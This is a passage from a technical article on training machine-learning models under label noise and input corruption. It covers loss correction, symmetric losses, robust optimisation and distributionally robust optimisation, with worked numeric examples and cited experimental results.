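Backward correction can make the loss negative. At η = 0.3, the corrected cross-entropy is −1.75 log p + 0.75 log(1 − p), which falls without limit as p approaches 1. A network flexible enough to memorise every observed label can therefore keep lowering its training loss indefinitely.

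Forward correction avoids this by applying the noise to the predictions. At η = 0.3, a predicted probability p becomes 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p, and training compares this with the noisy label. For the cat pictures, the best match is 0.3 + 0.4p = 0.7, which gives p = 1. The loss on any single example is never negative and never more than −log 0.3, or about 1.2.

Forward correction has a weaker guarantee, however, because it preserves only the best solution, whereas backward correction preserves the expected loss of every model. Forward correction's guarantee also holds only if the network can represent the true class probabilities and if predicting them minimises the expected loss, as it does with cross-entropy.

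Patrini and colleagues tested both corrections after switching 60% of the labels in some or all classes to a similar class. Their results for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, come from single training runs.

| Data | Cross-entropy, no added noise | Cross-entropy, noisy | Backward, T known | Forward, T known | Forward, T estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
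| Handwritten digits | 97.9% | 53.0% | 93.0% | 97.3% | 64.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.1% | 53.6% | 74.3% | 87.6% | 77.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.5% | 17.1% | 36.8% | 68.4% | 15.9% |

Both corrections are optimal with unlimited data, so Patrini and colleagues suspect that backward correction did worse because inverting T caused numerical problems or because the altered loss was harder to optimise.

### When the flip rates are wrong

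The last column of the table shows how much worse the correction does when T has to be estimated. Patrini and colleagues first train a network on the noisy labels and find the picture it most confidently assigns to each class. They assume that this picture truly belongs to the class and use the network's predicted probabilities for it as the flip rates. This requires each class to have such a clear example and the network to predict the noisy labels accurately. On CIFAR-100 the estimates were so poor that forward correction did slightly worse than no correction. Patrini and colleagues suggest that there were too few pictures per class.

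With backward correction, overestimating the flip rate can do more harm than underestimating it. Suppose the true rate is 0.3. Assuming 0.2 gives an expected loss of 0.83ℓ(t) + 0.17ℓ(t′), as if 17% of the labels were still wrong. Assuming 0.4 gives 1.5ℓ(t) − 0.5ℓ(t′). With cross-entropy, this expected loss falls without limit as the model becomes certain of the true label, even with unlimited data. Forward correction is less sensitive to a wrong estimate. For the cat pictures, its best prediction is p = 0.83 with an assumed rate of 0.2 and p = 1 with an assumed rate of 0.4.

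A network can still memorise wrong labels when the loss uses the right flip rates. In the cat example, no prediction based on the picture alone can bring the expected forward-corrected loss below 0.61, because the flips are unpredictable, but a network that memorises every label can bring its training loss down to 0.36. *Label Noise* (2023) therefore proposes keeping the training loss from falling below the lowest value achievable without memorising.

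### Convex losses and linear models

The logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for a linear classifier, is convex, meaning its graph never curves downwards. Training a linear model with it therefore cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. However, Philip Long and Rocco Servedio showed in a 2010 paper that convex losses can perform very badly when labels are flipped at random.

A linear classifier gives each input a score w·x and predicts the class from its sign. With labels +1 and −1, the margin m is the score times the label, so it is positive when the prediction is right. The theorem covers losses that are convex and non-increasing in m and approach zero as m grows. These include the logistic loss, log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and the exponential loss of AdaBoost, a method that combines many weak classifiers. For every such loss and every flip rate between 0 and ½, there is a data set that a linear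 classifier can classify perfectly, but minimising the loss on the noisy labels gives a classifier no better than guessing. *The perils of being unhinged* (2021) restates the theorem in this general form.

A small data set shows the effect. The positive class contains (1, 0), (0.05, 0.25) and two copies of (0.05, −0.05), and the negative class contains their mirror images through the origin. The sign of the first coordinate separates the classes perfectly. With a flip rate of 0.3 and unlimited data, the logistic loss is lowest at about w = (0.97, 1.70). The score of (0.05, −0.05) is then 0.05 × (0.97 − 1.70), which is negative, so both copies and their mirror images, half the data, are misclassified.

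If no labels were flipped, the weights could grow until every margin was large. But a large margin incurs a high loss when the label is wrong, so the best margin for each example is 0.85. Bringing the margin of (0.05, 0.25) closer to 0.85 requires a large second weight, which puts (0.05, −0.05) on the wrong side of the boundary.

Backward correction fixes the example by changing the logistic loss to log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) − 0.75m. This loss is still convex, but it does not level off at zero, so the theorem does not apply.

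The theorem also does not apply to the unhinged loss, 1 − m. This loss is symmetric, since (1 − m) + (1 + m) = 2, and apart from rescaling it is the only convex symmetric loss for two classes. Symmetry means ℓ(m) = C − ℓ(−m), so a convex ℓ is also concave and must be a straight line. Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, prove a similar result for many classes, provided the loss treats all classes alike and does not rise with the score of the labelled class. Their version of the unhinged loss is the average score over all classes minus the score of the labelled class.

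The unhinged loss is a straight line, which has no lowest point, so the designer has to limit the size of the weights or scores. With such a limit, its best solution classifies all the examples above correctly. However, if (0.05, 0.25) were (0.05, 5) instead, the flips would still not change the best solution, but that solution would get half the data wrong even with perfect labels.

*What killed the Convex Booster?* (2022) quotes later papers, some of which treat the theorem as proof that any method with a convex loss is unsuited to label noise. But *Composite Binary Losses* (2009) found it unclear whether the loss, the algorithm or the combination was to blame. In the example, the restricted model is part of the cause. A model that could score each point separately would give each a margin of 0.85 and classify all of them correctly.

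### Slow learning with symmetric losses

The absolute loss has a practical drawback in deep networks. Its slope with respect to the score of the labelled class has size p(1 − p), while that of cross-entropy has size 1 − p. At the start of training with 100 classes, p is about 0.01, so the slope of the absolute loss is about a hundred times smaller. The factor p reduces the influence of labels to which the network assigns low probability. This helps if those labels are wrong, but early in training the network assigns low probability to nearly every correct label too.

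On clean CIFAR-100, Lemire Paquin and colleagues measured 16.7% accuracy with the absolute loss and 77.3% with cross-entropy. They combined the absolute loss with their unhinged loss, whose slope does not shrink. The combination, α-MAE, is still symmetric. It reached 74.0% on clean labels and 65.9% with 40% of labels flipped at random, where cross-entropy reached 47.8%.

The training schedule can matter as much as the loss. When 40% of the CIFAR-100 labels were switched to a similar class, the unhinged loss gave 42.6% accuracy with a learning rate that fell gradually and 64.8% with one that stayed constant until a single cut near the end. The same change raised accuracy with cross-entropy by less than four percentage points. The theory of symmetric losses describes the best solution but doesn't establish whether training will find it.

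### Flips that depend on the input

People mislabel some pictures more often than others. If the flip rate is η(x) for input x, the noisy risk for a symmetric loss with two classes is

E[(1 − 2η(x))ℓ] + a constant

Examples that people often mislabel now count for less. Suppose 60% of pictures are blurred, and annotators mislabel 40% of the blurred pictures but only 10% of the sharp ones. One model is right on every blurred picture and wrong on every sharp one, and another does the reverse. The first has the lower true error, 40%. But blurred pictures have a weight of 0.2 and sharp ones 0.8, so the weighted error is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 for the first model and 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for the second. Minimising the weighted error therefore gives the second model, whose true error is 60%.

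If one model has zero loss on every clean example, the weights don't change which model is best. Ghosh and colleagues prove that symmetric losses then tolerate input-dependent flips with rates below one half. If the lowest achievable clean risk is a positive value ρ, they prove that the model with the lowest risk on the noisy labels has a clean risk of at most ρ/(1 − 2η_max), where η_max is the highest flip rate. With ρ = 0.05 and η_max = 0.4, the bound is 0.25.

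A flexible model can also avoid the problem by fitting every region separately. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves that a model approaches the best classifier for clean data if it minimises the noisy risk well enough, but notes that a restricted class of models, such as linear ones, may be unable to do so.

Flips chosen by an adversary are worse, because the flip rate can exceed one half in part of the data. If an adversary mislabels every picture of a rare dog breed, η(x) is 1 for those pictures and the weight is −1, so training rewards wrong answers. If the breed makes up 1% of the data, the average flip rate is only 0.01, and a correction for that rate would change the loss by about 1%. A loss between 0 and 1 limits the total damage, because changing a share ε of the labels alters any model's average loss by at most ε. With enough data, the chosen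 model is therefore at most 2ε worse than the best one, but all of that damage can fall on the one breed. Trimming, which drops the examples with the highest losses, needs only a limit on the number of bad labels.

### Tests on labels from people

*Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) still describes input-independent label flips as the common assumption. To test methods without this assumption, researchers use CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, which contain the CIFAR photographs with labels from paid online annotators. Using the first label submitted for each picture in CIFAR-10N makes 17.23% of the labels wrong, according to *LARP* (2025). In a harder version, a picture gets a wrong label whenever at least one of three annotators gave one.

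Lemire Paquin and colleagues tuned their losses on artificial noise and used the same settings on the human labels. Their comparison includes ANL-CE, a robust loss from 2023.

| Loss | CIFAR-10N, first label | CIFAR-10N, worst label | CIFAR-100N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unhinged | 88.5% | 77.2% | 54.3% |
| ANL-CE | 88.7% | 80.2% | 56.4% |
| α-MAE | 89.6% | 81.3% | 59.4% |

This comparison has no result for ordinary cross-entropy, but *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025) reports one for CIFAR-100N. Cross-entropy reached 55.5%, forward correction with an estimated matrix reached 57.0%, and the paper's own method reached 62.2%. These are the accuracies at the best point in training, which a user without clean test labels could not identify. Even so, forward correction gained only 1.5 points over cross-entropy, far less than the 51 points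 it gained on artificially mislabelled CIFAR-100 with a known matrix.

Methods can also be too closely fitted to artificial noise. *Holistic Reliability Propagation* (2026) reports 84.3% for its method on Animal-10N, a set of animal pictures with real labelling errors. Several methods that do well on artificial noise did worse on this set.

A small set of reliable labels may help more than correcting the loss. Patrini and colleagues also used a million clothing pictures with noisy labels, and estimated the flip rates from 50,000 pictures that also had curated labels. Forward correction raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.8%. Training on the curated labels alone gave 75.2%, and using them to refine the forward-corrected network gave 80.4%.

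### From corrupted labels to corrupted inputs

Iacovissi, Lu and Williamson (2023), in *Corruptions of Supervised Learning Problems*, ask how far loss correction extends. They start from an identity: the average loss on corrupted data equals the average, over clean data, of a loss that has itself been averaged over the corruption. With flipped labels, this averaged loss is

(1 − η)ℓ(f(x), y) + ηℓ(f(x), y′)

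where y′ is the other label. It depends on the model f only through its prediction at x. With noise u in the input, the averaged loss is E[ℓ(f(x + u), y)], which depends on the predictions at all the points around x. In the terms of Iacovissi and colleagues, label corruption changes only the loss, while input corruption also changes the class of models.

This holds even if the flip rate η(x) depends on the input, although the loss then varies between inputs. A designer who knew η(x) for every picture could correct the loss for each one with its own weights.

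Input noise is harder to correct for than label noise. A learner that sees a possibly flipped label can still compute the loss for both labels, but one that sees a noisy input cannot compute the prediction at the true input, which it does not know. Sometimes it can correct the loss without that prediction, as when subtracting 0.25w² corrected the squared loss of the linear model. The absolute loss |wx − y| has no such correction under Gaussian noise, because averaging any function of the noisy input over the noise gives a smooth function of the true input, and the absolute loss has a kink where wx = y.

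Iacovissi and colleagues therefore relax the requirements on a correction and derive formulas for corrupted inputs, and for inputs and labels corrupted together. The formulas use a Bayesian inverse of the corruption, which gives the probability of each clean example given the corrupted one. These probabilities depend on the clean distribution as well as on the corruption. For example, correcting for a camera's blur requires knowing both exactly how the camera blurs pictures and which sharp pictures are likely, whereas correcting random label flips requires only the flip rates.

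If the corruption changes only how often each input appears, and not how labels relate to inputs, a simpler repair is to weight each example by the ratio of its clean probability to its corrupted probability. This works only if every input that occurs in the clean data can also occur in the corrupted data. If a data logger has lost the highest tenth of its readings, for example, weighting the remaining readings cannot recover the missing ones.

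## Training against the worst perturbation of each example

Correcting a loss for noisy inputs requires the probability law of the noise. A designer who knows only how large the errors can be may turn to robust optimisation, which replaces the law with a set of possible errors and prepares for the worst of them. Soyster proposed this in 1973, and researchers took it up widely in the late 1990s, according to Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*. Applied to training data, it lets every input move by a distance of up to r:

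minimise over θ: (1/n) Σ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ r of ℓ(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ)

The maximum takes the place of the average in data augmentation.

### The worst perturbation of a linear model

In a linear model with score w·x + b, a perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. The largest change that a perturbation of length 1 can cause is the dual norm of the weights, ‖w‖∗. If the designer measures perturbations by Euclidean length, the dual norm is the Euclidean length of w. If the designer measures them by the largest change to any coordinate, it is the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

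Support vector machines, a standard type of classifier, use the hinge loss max(0, 1 − m), where m is the margin. A perturbation of length r can lower the margin by at most r‖w‖∗, so the worst-case loss is

max(0, 1 − m + r‖w‖∗)

Suppose r‖w‖∗ is 0.2. The loss stays at 0 for an example with a margin of 1.5, rises from 0 to 0.1 for one with a margin of 1.1, and rises from 4 to 4.2 for a badly misclassified example with a margin of −3.

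In regression, let e = y − w·x − b be the residual. With squared loss the worst case is

(|e| + r‖w‖∗)² = e² + 2r|e|‖w‖∗ + r²‖w‖∗²

*Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (2020) shows that, with Euclidean perturbations, the adversary moves the input the full distance r along w, in whichever direction increases the existing error. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) derives the formula for the worst-case loss under any norm and extends it to other convex losses, including those used in classification. Because the formula has no inner maximum, fairly simple algorithms can minimise it. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (2024) does so by solving a series of weighted ridge regressions.

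The middle term separates this method from noise augmentation, where it averages to zero. The adversary always enlarges the residual, and the loss it adds grows with the size of the residual. If r‖w‖∗ is 0.5, the adversary adds 0.35 to the loss for a residual of 0.1 (from 0.01 to 0.36) and 10.25 for a residual of 10 (from 100 to 110.25). The examples that already fit worst therefore gain the most loss, whether they are difficult or wrong.

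A wrong example can therefore do damage that it would not do in ordinary training. Suppose nine measurements at x = 1 or x = −1 satisfy y = 2x exactly, and a fault produces a tenth at x = 0 with y = 100. For a line through the origin, least squares gives a slope of 2, because a point at x = 0 does not affect it. If the line is instead fitted against the worst shift of up to 0.1 in each x, the best slope falls to 0.85. The middle term penalises the slope in proportion to the sum of the absolute residuals, and the faulty point supplies nearly all of that sum. Without that point, the slope would stay at 2.

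### Equivalence with familiar penalties

These worst-case losses resemble ordinary losses with a penalty on large weights. Under some conditions the two are exactly the same. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, replaced the separate limit on each example with one budget for the whole training set, Σ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ c. They proved that the worst total hinge loss is then

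Σ max(0, 1 − mᵢ) + c‖w‖∗

which is the objective of a support vector machine with a norm penalty. (The usual machine squares the norm, which gives the same solutions for a different penalty strength.)

The proof starts from the fact that moving an example a distance d raises its hinge loss by at most d‖w‖∗, so the whole budget can add at most c‖w‖∗. The adversary reaches that limit by using the whole budget on one misclassified example, whose loss starts to rise immediately. A correctly classified example with a large margin would have to move some distance before its loss rose. The theorem therefore requires that no linear classifier separates the training classes perfectly, so that a misclassified example always exists. For separable data, the penalised loss is only an upper bound on the worst case.

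An adversary who can move only one example by c is therefore as harmful as one who can divide c among all the examples. If the adversary can move each of the n examples by c, the total budget is nc and the penalty can be up to n times larger. Xu and colleagues consider separate limits for each example too conservative when the disturbance is neutral noise. They use the theorem to explain an earlier finding that an ordinary regularised classifier often outperforms one trained against separate worst-case perturbations.

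For regression, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, limited the disturbance of each feature. If the training inputs form a table with one row per example and one column per feature, the adversary may add to column j any list of n numbers whose Euclidean length is at most cⱼ. The worst case is

max ‖y − (X + Δ)w‖ = ‖y − Xw‖ + Σ cⱼ|wⱼ|

By the triangle inequality, the left side cannot exceed the right. The adversary achieves equality by making each column's disturbance parallel to the residual vector, with signs chosen so that the disturbances add rather than cancel.

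This is a form of the lasso when the limits are equal and the columns are scaled to the same length. The lasso is a regression method that penalises the sum of absolute weights and sets many weights to zero. Under the robust interpretation, a feature keeps a non-zero weight only if it remains relevant under every permitted disturbance.

The equivalence holds for the residual norm, whereas the usual lasso squares it. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) gives the theorem that for every penalty strength in one form, some strength in the other has the same solutions. The conversion depends on the data. Comparing the slopes of the two objectives shows that a strength of λ in the unsquared form corresponds to 2λ‖y − Xw‖ in the squared form, with the residuals taken at the solution. A large outlier increases this norm, so the same limit on the disturbance corresponds to a much heavier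 lasso penalty.

Other limits on the table give other penalties. A joint limit on all its entries penalises the Euclidean length of w, as in the earlier work that Xu and colleagues generalise. *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization* (2014) allows both featurewise and overall disturbances and obtains the elastic net, a mixture of the lasso and ridge regression. Limits on rows give the per-example method, which for squared loss is close but not identical to the lasso or ridge regression. Using ten variables from 442 diabetes patients, Ribeiro and colleagues found that the lasso and training against separate changes to each coordinate gave almost indistinguishable weights across the whole range of penalty strengths.

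### Letting the adversary move probability mass

Distributionally robust optimisation, in which the adversary chooses a distribution, is older than this per-example method. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann trace it to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand. Ambiguity sets based on Wasserstein distance came later.

The order-p Wasserstein distance generalises the average distance used so far, which is order 1:

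W_p(P, Q) = min over couplings of (E‖X − Y‖ᵖ)^(1/p)

The order p sets how quickly the budget used by moving mass grows with distance. Under order 2, moving mass twice as far uses four times as much of the budget. As p tends to infinity, no mass can move further than the radius ρ, and the method becomes per-example robust optimisation with r = ρ.

A search over all nearby distributions looks hopeless, but a duality theorem reduces it to a separate problem for each example. Writing P̂ for the training sample, Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give it as

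max over W_p(Q, P̂) ≤ ρ of E_Q[ℓ(θ, x)] = min over γ ≥ 0 of { γρᵖ + (1/n) Σ max over z of [ℓ(θ, z) − γ‖z − xᵢ‖ᵖ] }

The number γ is a penalty per unit of transport. If the adversary faces this penalty instead of a limit on total transport, it can treat each example separately and move it to the point z that maximises the added loss minus the penalty. An adversary that stays within the limit would incur a penalty of at most γρᵖ, so the right-hand side is at least as large as the left for every γ. The theorem shows that the two sides are equal when γ minimises the right-hand side.

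Suppose the loss of a linear model changes by at most L for each unit change in its score. Its Lipschitz constant with respect to the input is then L‖w‖∗. Under order 1, no move is profitable at a price of L‖w‖∗ or more, and every example stays where it is. Setting γ = L‖w‖∗ gives

(1/n) Σ ℓ(θ, xᵢ) + ρL‖w‖∗

This is an upper bound on the worst case. For a convex loss such as the hinge, logistic or absolute loss, it is exact if inputs may move anywhere and labels stay fixed, because with any smaller penalty per unit distance, the adversary could increase the penalised loss without limit by moving mass further. The hinge loss has L = 1, so the result is the regularised support vector machine again, with c = nρ. This equivalence now holds even for separable data, since the adversary can move a tiny fraction of an example's mass far past the boundary.

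Squared loss has no finite Lipschitz constant. It eventually grows faster than any fixed price per unit of distance, so the worst case under order 1 is infinite for every model that uses its inputs, and the learner cannot rank the models. Li and colleagues note that this happens with any loss that grows like a power of the score greater than 1. The designer must either choose a loss with bounded slope or raise the order of the distance. Under order 2, the duality formula for squared loss gives

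(√S + ρ‖w‖∗)²

where S is the mean squared residual. Apart from scaling, this has the same solutions as minimising ‖y − Xw‖ plus a norm penalty, the form Xu and colleagues derived for the lasso. The order-2 adversary moves each input by an amount proportional to its residual, so most of its budget goes to the examples that already fit worst.

### A training procedure for neural networks

Deep networks have no such formula, because their score is not linear in the input. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, therefore fix the price γ in advance and let the radius be whatever results:

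minimise over θ: (1/n) Σ max over z of [ℓ(θ, z) − γ‖z − xᵢ‖²]

Their algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Draw a training example xᵢ.
2. Starting from xᵢ, change the input by gradient ascent to increase ℓ(θ, z) − γ‖z − xᵢ‖², keeping the label fixed. Call the resulting point ẑ.
3. Compute the gradient of the ordinary loss with respect to θ at ẑ.
4. Adjust θ to lower that loss.

Step 3 can treat ẑ as fixed, even though it depends on θ, because small changes in ẑ at the maximum leave the penalised loss unchanged to first order.

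Step 2 is reliable only if γ is large enough. The penalty must curve the function downward more sharply than the loss can curve it upward, so that the function has a single peak, which gradient ascent can find. Sinha and colleagues prove that training then approaches a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, at the usual rate for such problems, up to an error from stopping the ascent early. A large γ also keeps the perturbations small, so the guarantee covers only small to moderate robustness.

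The loss must also be smooth in the input. Many networks use ReLU units, whose output has a kink at zero. Finding the worst perturbation for these networks is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is believed to exist. Sinha and colleagues recommend smooth units instead. Training took 5 to 10 times as long as empirical risk minimisation, and about as long as other forms of adversarial training. Those other methods usually limit each perturbation to a fixed ball, and their inner search may miss the worst perturbation.

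The duality theorem also gives a certificate that, for any limit ρ on the mean squared movement, the worst-case loss on the training data is at most γρ plus the average penalised loss. Sinha and colleagues add a term for sampling error to extend this bound to the distribution the data came from.

### What happens to outliers

On the ten readings, nine sound ones centred on 0 and a faulty 10, these methods resist contamination no better than the ordinary mean under order 2 with squared loss. The adversary may now move the readings themselves, and the worst case for an estimate θ is (√S + ρ)², where S is the mean of (θ − xᵢ)² and ρ is the radius. Adding ρ to √S does not change where S is smallest, so the estimate is the mean, 1.0, for every radius. The procedure of Sinha and colleagues gives the same answer. With γ = 3 and θ = 1, gradient ascent moves the reading of 10 to 14.5 and the reading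 of 0 to −0.5. Every deviation from θ grows by half, so the positive and negative deviations still cancel.

Under order 1 with absolute loss, the worst-case loss is the mean of |θ − xᵢ| plus ρ, so the estimate is the median, 0.1, as it would be without an adversary.

The table adds the line with the faulty point at (0, 100), where the adversary may move only x.

| Loss and adversary | Estimate from the ten readings | Slope of the line (clean value 2) |
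|---|---|---|
| Squared, none | 1.0 | 2 |
| Squared, order-2 Wasserstein | 1.0 (any ρ) | 0 (ρ = 0.1) |
| Squared, separate ball for each example | 0.7 (r = 0.5) | 0.85 (r = 0.1) |
| Absolute, none | 0.1 | 2 |
| Absolute, order-1 Wasserstein | 0.1 (any ρ) | 2 (ρ = 0.1) |

The one apparent exception is the estimate of 0.7. For the ten readings, the worst case within separate balls is

Σ (θ − xᵢ)² + 2r Σ |θ − xᵢ| + nr²

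so the ball adds a multiple of the absolute loss to the squared loss and draws the estimate from the mean towards the median. The outlier gains the most loss, but the extra pull on θ is equally strong for every reading. This protection is incidental and weak. The estimate reaches 0.2 only when r is 4, twice the entire range of the sound readings, and on the line the same term does harm. Whatever resistance these methods show comes from the absolute loss, whether the designer chose it or the ball introduced it.

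A larger ambiguity set does not help the learner find the clean data. The nine sound readings lie at an order-1 distance of 1.0 from the contaminated ten, so a ball with ρ = 1 contains them. But the adversary picks the distribution with the highest loss, so it moves readings away from the estimate and never corrects the outlier. The same is true of labels. *Distributionally Robust Learning* (Chen and Paschalidis, 2020) describes a support vector machine trained against an adversary who may flip up to a fixed number of labels. If a label is already wrong and the model fits it badly, flipping it back would lower the loss, so the adversary leaves it wrong and flips correct labels instead.

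Chen and Paschalidis nevertheless cite outliers in medical records as a reason for distributionally robust learning, and illustrate the problem with a least-squares line tilted by a few outliers. By the arithmetic above, the ambiguity set alone would not correct that tilt. In their paper on support vector machines, Xu and colleagues distinguish robust optimisation from robust statistics, which studies how much an estimator changes when the data distribution changes slightly. They cite proofs that many kernel classifiers, including support vector machines, have a finite influence function, meaning that the effect of an infinitesimal share of contamination is limited relative to the size of that share.

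When a model has more weights than training examples, a small radius gives no protection against wrong targets. Such a model can usually fit every target exactly, including the wrong ones, and the minimum-norm interpolator is the exact fit with the smallest dual norm. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that this interpolator minimises the per-example worst-case loss for every radius up to a threshold that they compute from the data. Ridge regression and the lasso approach an exact fit only as their penalties shrink to zero.

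For a single training example with x = 1 and y = 1, the worst-case loss is the square of |1 − w| + r|w|. When r is below 1, raising w from 0 to 1 reduces the residual |1 − w| faster than it increases the penalty r|w|, so the best w is exactly 1. When r is above 1, the best w is 0. If the label were wrong, the learner would therefore either fit it perfectly or learn nothing, depending on r.

### Choosing the radius

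A designer who knows something about the measurement error can use it to set the radius. In their lasso paper, Xu and colleagues set the limit for each feature so that the real disturbance has only a small, chosen probability of exceeding it. They can bound this probability even if they know only the mean and variance of the noise. For support vector machines, they suggest splitting the training set in half, treating one half as a disturbed copy of the other, and using the size and direction of the differences to choose the norm and the penalty.

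The radius ρ can instead cover sampling error. For data in a bounded region of m dimensions, the order-1 distance between n examples and their source shrinks roughly as n^(−1/m), according to Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues. If ρ is at least that distance, the worst-case loss is at least the expected loss under the source. In ten dimensions, though, halving the distance takes about 1,000 times as many examples, so a radius chosen this way stays large.

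Ribeiro and colleagues found a way to set the radius for sparse regression without knowing the noise level. When each coordinate of the input may change separately, they set the radius in proportion to M√(log p / n), where M is the largest input value and p is the number of inputs. The lasso achieves the same error bound, but its penalty must also be proportional to the standard deviation of the noise in y. The worst-case loss does not need this factor because its middle term already grows with the residuals. In a test predicting a wheat trait from genes, a radius computed from simulated noise performed about as well as a lasso penalty tuned by cross-validation. The advantage depends on the residuals being ordinary noise, since the same scaling let the faulty point flatten the line.

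With too large a radius, the model stops using its inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that all the weights are zero exactly when

r ≥ ‖Σ xᵢyᵢ‖ / Σ |yᵢ|

For the nine sound points on the line, the threshold is 18/18 = 1. The faulty point adds 100 to the denominator and nothing to the numerator, which lowers the threshold to 18/118, or about 0.15. A radius that preserves the slope on clean data can therefore reduce it to zero once the data contain an outlier. Even below the threshold, a larger radius flattens the fit, adding to any flattening caused by measurement noise. In the experiments of Ribeiro and colleagues, the best training radius sometimes differed from the size of the perturbations at test time, so matching the radius expected in use is not always best.

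### Guarantees for a fixed radius

If the radius only compensates for sampling error, it should shrink as the data grow, until the method becomes empirical risk minimisation. But if it represents perturbations that the model will meet in use, it has to stay fixed, and we need a proof that robust training on a sample approaches robust training on the whole distribution. Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, prove this for more kinds of adversary than earlier work, which covered the Wasserstein distances.

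They allow, for example, an adversary who can move an input freely within a small ball but incurs a growing penalty for moving it further. In earlier experiments, such soft limits had made networks more robust than hard limits did. For classification, their results also cover an adversary who both moves examples and changes their weights. For the Wasserstein distances themselves, their bounds depend more favourably on a small fixed radius than previous bounds for this setting.

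For an adversary who only moves examples, the result compares the lowest worst-case loss achievable on n examples with the lowest achievable on the full distribution. The probability that one exceeds the other by 2D + t or more is at most

exp(−2nt²/β²)

where β is an upper limit on the loss and D measures the complexity of the class of models. Under suitable conditions, D falls to zero as n grows. With β = 1, n = 1,000 and t = 0.05, the probability is at most e⁻⁵, or 0.7%. Birrell and Shen also show that the model trained on the sample is nearly optimal for the full distribution.

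The theorems require a bounded loss that changes at a limited rate with the input, which rules out squared loss on unbounded data. They also assume the examples are independent draws from a single distribution. If a faulty instrument produces a tenth of the readings, that distribution includes the faulty readings, so more data brings the learner closer to the robust solution for the contaminated distribution.

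## Training against the worst reweighting of the data, and why outliers take over

The adversary in the Wasserstein methods moves examples to places where the model does badly. Another form of DRO leaves every example where it is and lets the adversary change only how much each one counts. This suits shifts in the mix of cases, as when a speech recogniser that learned mostly from one accent starts work where a different accent is common. The adversary replaces the equal weights 1/n with weights wᵢ that add up to 1, and the learner solves

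minimise over θ: max over w of Σ wᵢℓ(θ, xᵢ)

With no limit on the weights, the adversary would put everything on the single worst example.

### Limiting how uneven the weights can be

Let L = nwᵢ be the factor by which the adversary multiplies the weight of example i. These factors average 1. An f-divergence is the average of f(L), where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. It is zero for equal weights and tends to grow as they become more uneven. The ambiguity set contains every weighting whose divergence is at most ρ. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, work mainly with the Cressie-Read family of functions:

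f(t) = (tᵏ − kt + k − 1)/(k(k − 1)), with k > 1

Setting k = 2 gives the chi-squared divergence, which is half the average of (L − 1)². As k approaches 1, the family approaches the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of L log L.

Duality again simplifies the problem, this time to a search over one number η:

max over Q of E_Q[ℓ] = min over η of { η + c(E[(ℓ − η)₊^q])^(1/q) }

Here q = k/(k − 1), c = (1 + k(k − 1)ρ)^(1/k), and E without a subscript is the ordinary average over the examples. The term (ℓ − η)₊ is the amount by which the loss ℓ exceeds η, or zero if it does not.

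Half of the proof is short. Because the factors L average 1, the limit on the divergence amounts to E[Lᵏ] ≤ cᵏ. For any η,

E[Lℓ] = η + E[L(ℓ − η)] ≤ η + E[L(ℓ − η)₊]

Hölder's inequality, which bounds the average of a product, then implies that the last term is at most c(E[(ℓ − η)₊^q])^(1/q). The right-hand side of the formula is therefore at least as large as the left for every η, and Duchi and Namkoong prove that the two sides are equal at the best η.

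The number η acts as a threshold, and examples with losses below it get no weight. In chi-squared DRO, where q = 2, the weight of an example is proportional to the excess of its loss over η. As k grows without limit, q falls to 1, and the formula becomes

CVaR_α = min over η of { η + (1/α)E[(ℓ − η)₊] }

The conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst share α of the examples. The CVaR adversary may multiply any example's weight by up to 1/α. With ten examples and α = 0.2, it puts half the total weight on each of the worst two.

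For the same ρ, a smaller k allows more uneven weights, but learning takes more data. Duchi and Namkoong show that the gap between the learner's worst-case loss and the lowest achievable worst-case loss shrinks roughly as n^(−1/max(q, 2)). Halving the gap takes about four times as many examples when k = 2 and eight times as many when k = 1.5.

### A bound for groups that nobody has identified

The purpose of these methods is to protect small groups that a low average loss can hide. Suppose a group makes up a share p of the data, and p is at least α. Multiplying the weight of every member by 1/p and of everyone else by 0 turns the weighted loss into the group's average loss. Since 1/p is no more than 1/α, the CVaR adversary could choose these weights, and therefore

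average loss in the group ≤ CVaR_α

The bound covers every group of that size at once, and the designer does not need to know who belongs to which group. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) states the same guarantee for chi-squared DRO with ρ = ½(1/α − 1)², whose worst-case loss is at least as high as CVaR. Zhai's doctoral thesis, *Contextures* (2025), adds the condition that the smallest group makes up at most 1/e (about 37%) of the data.

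The protection raises average loss even on clean data. Duchi and Namkoong simulated a regression in which the relationship between inputs and target changed for one example in twenty. The robust models had lower losses at the 90th percentile than ordinarily trained models, but slightly higher average losses.

### The ten readings again

Ordinary training on the nine sound readings and the faulty 10 gives an estimate of 1.0. Suppose the learner instead minimises the average squared loss over the worst two readings. For any estimate θ between 0 and 4.7, the worst two are 10 and −1, and the objective is

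½[(10 − θ)² + (θ + 1)²]

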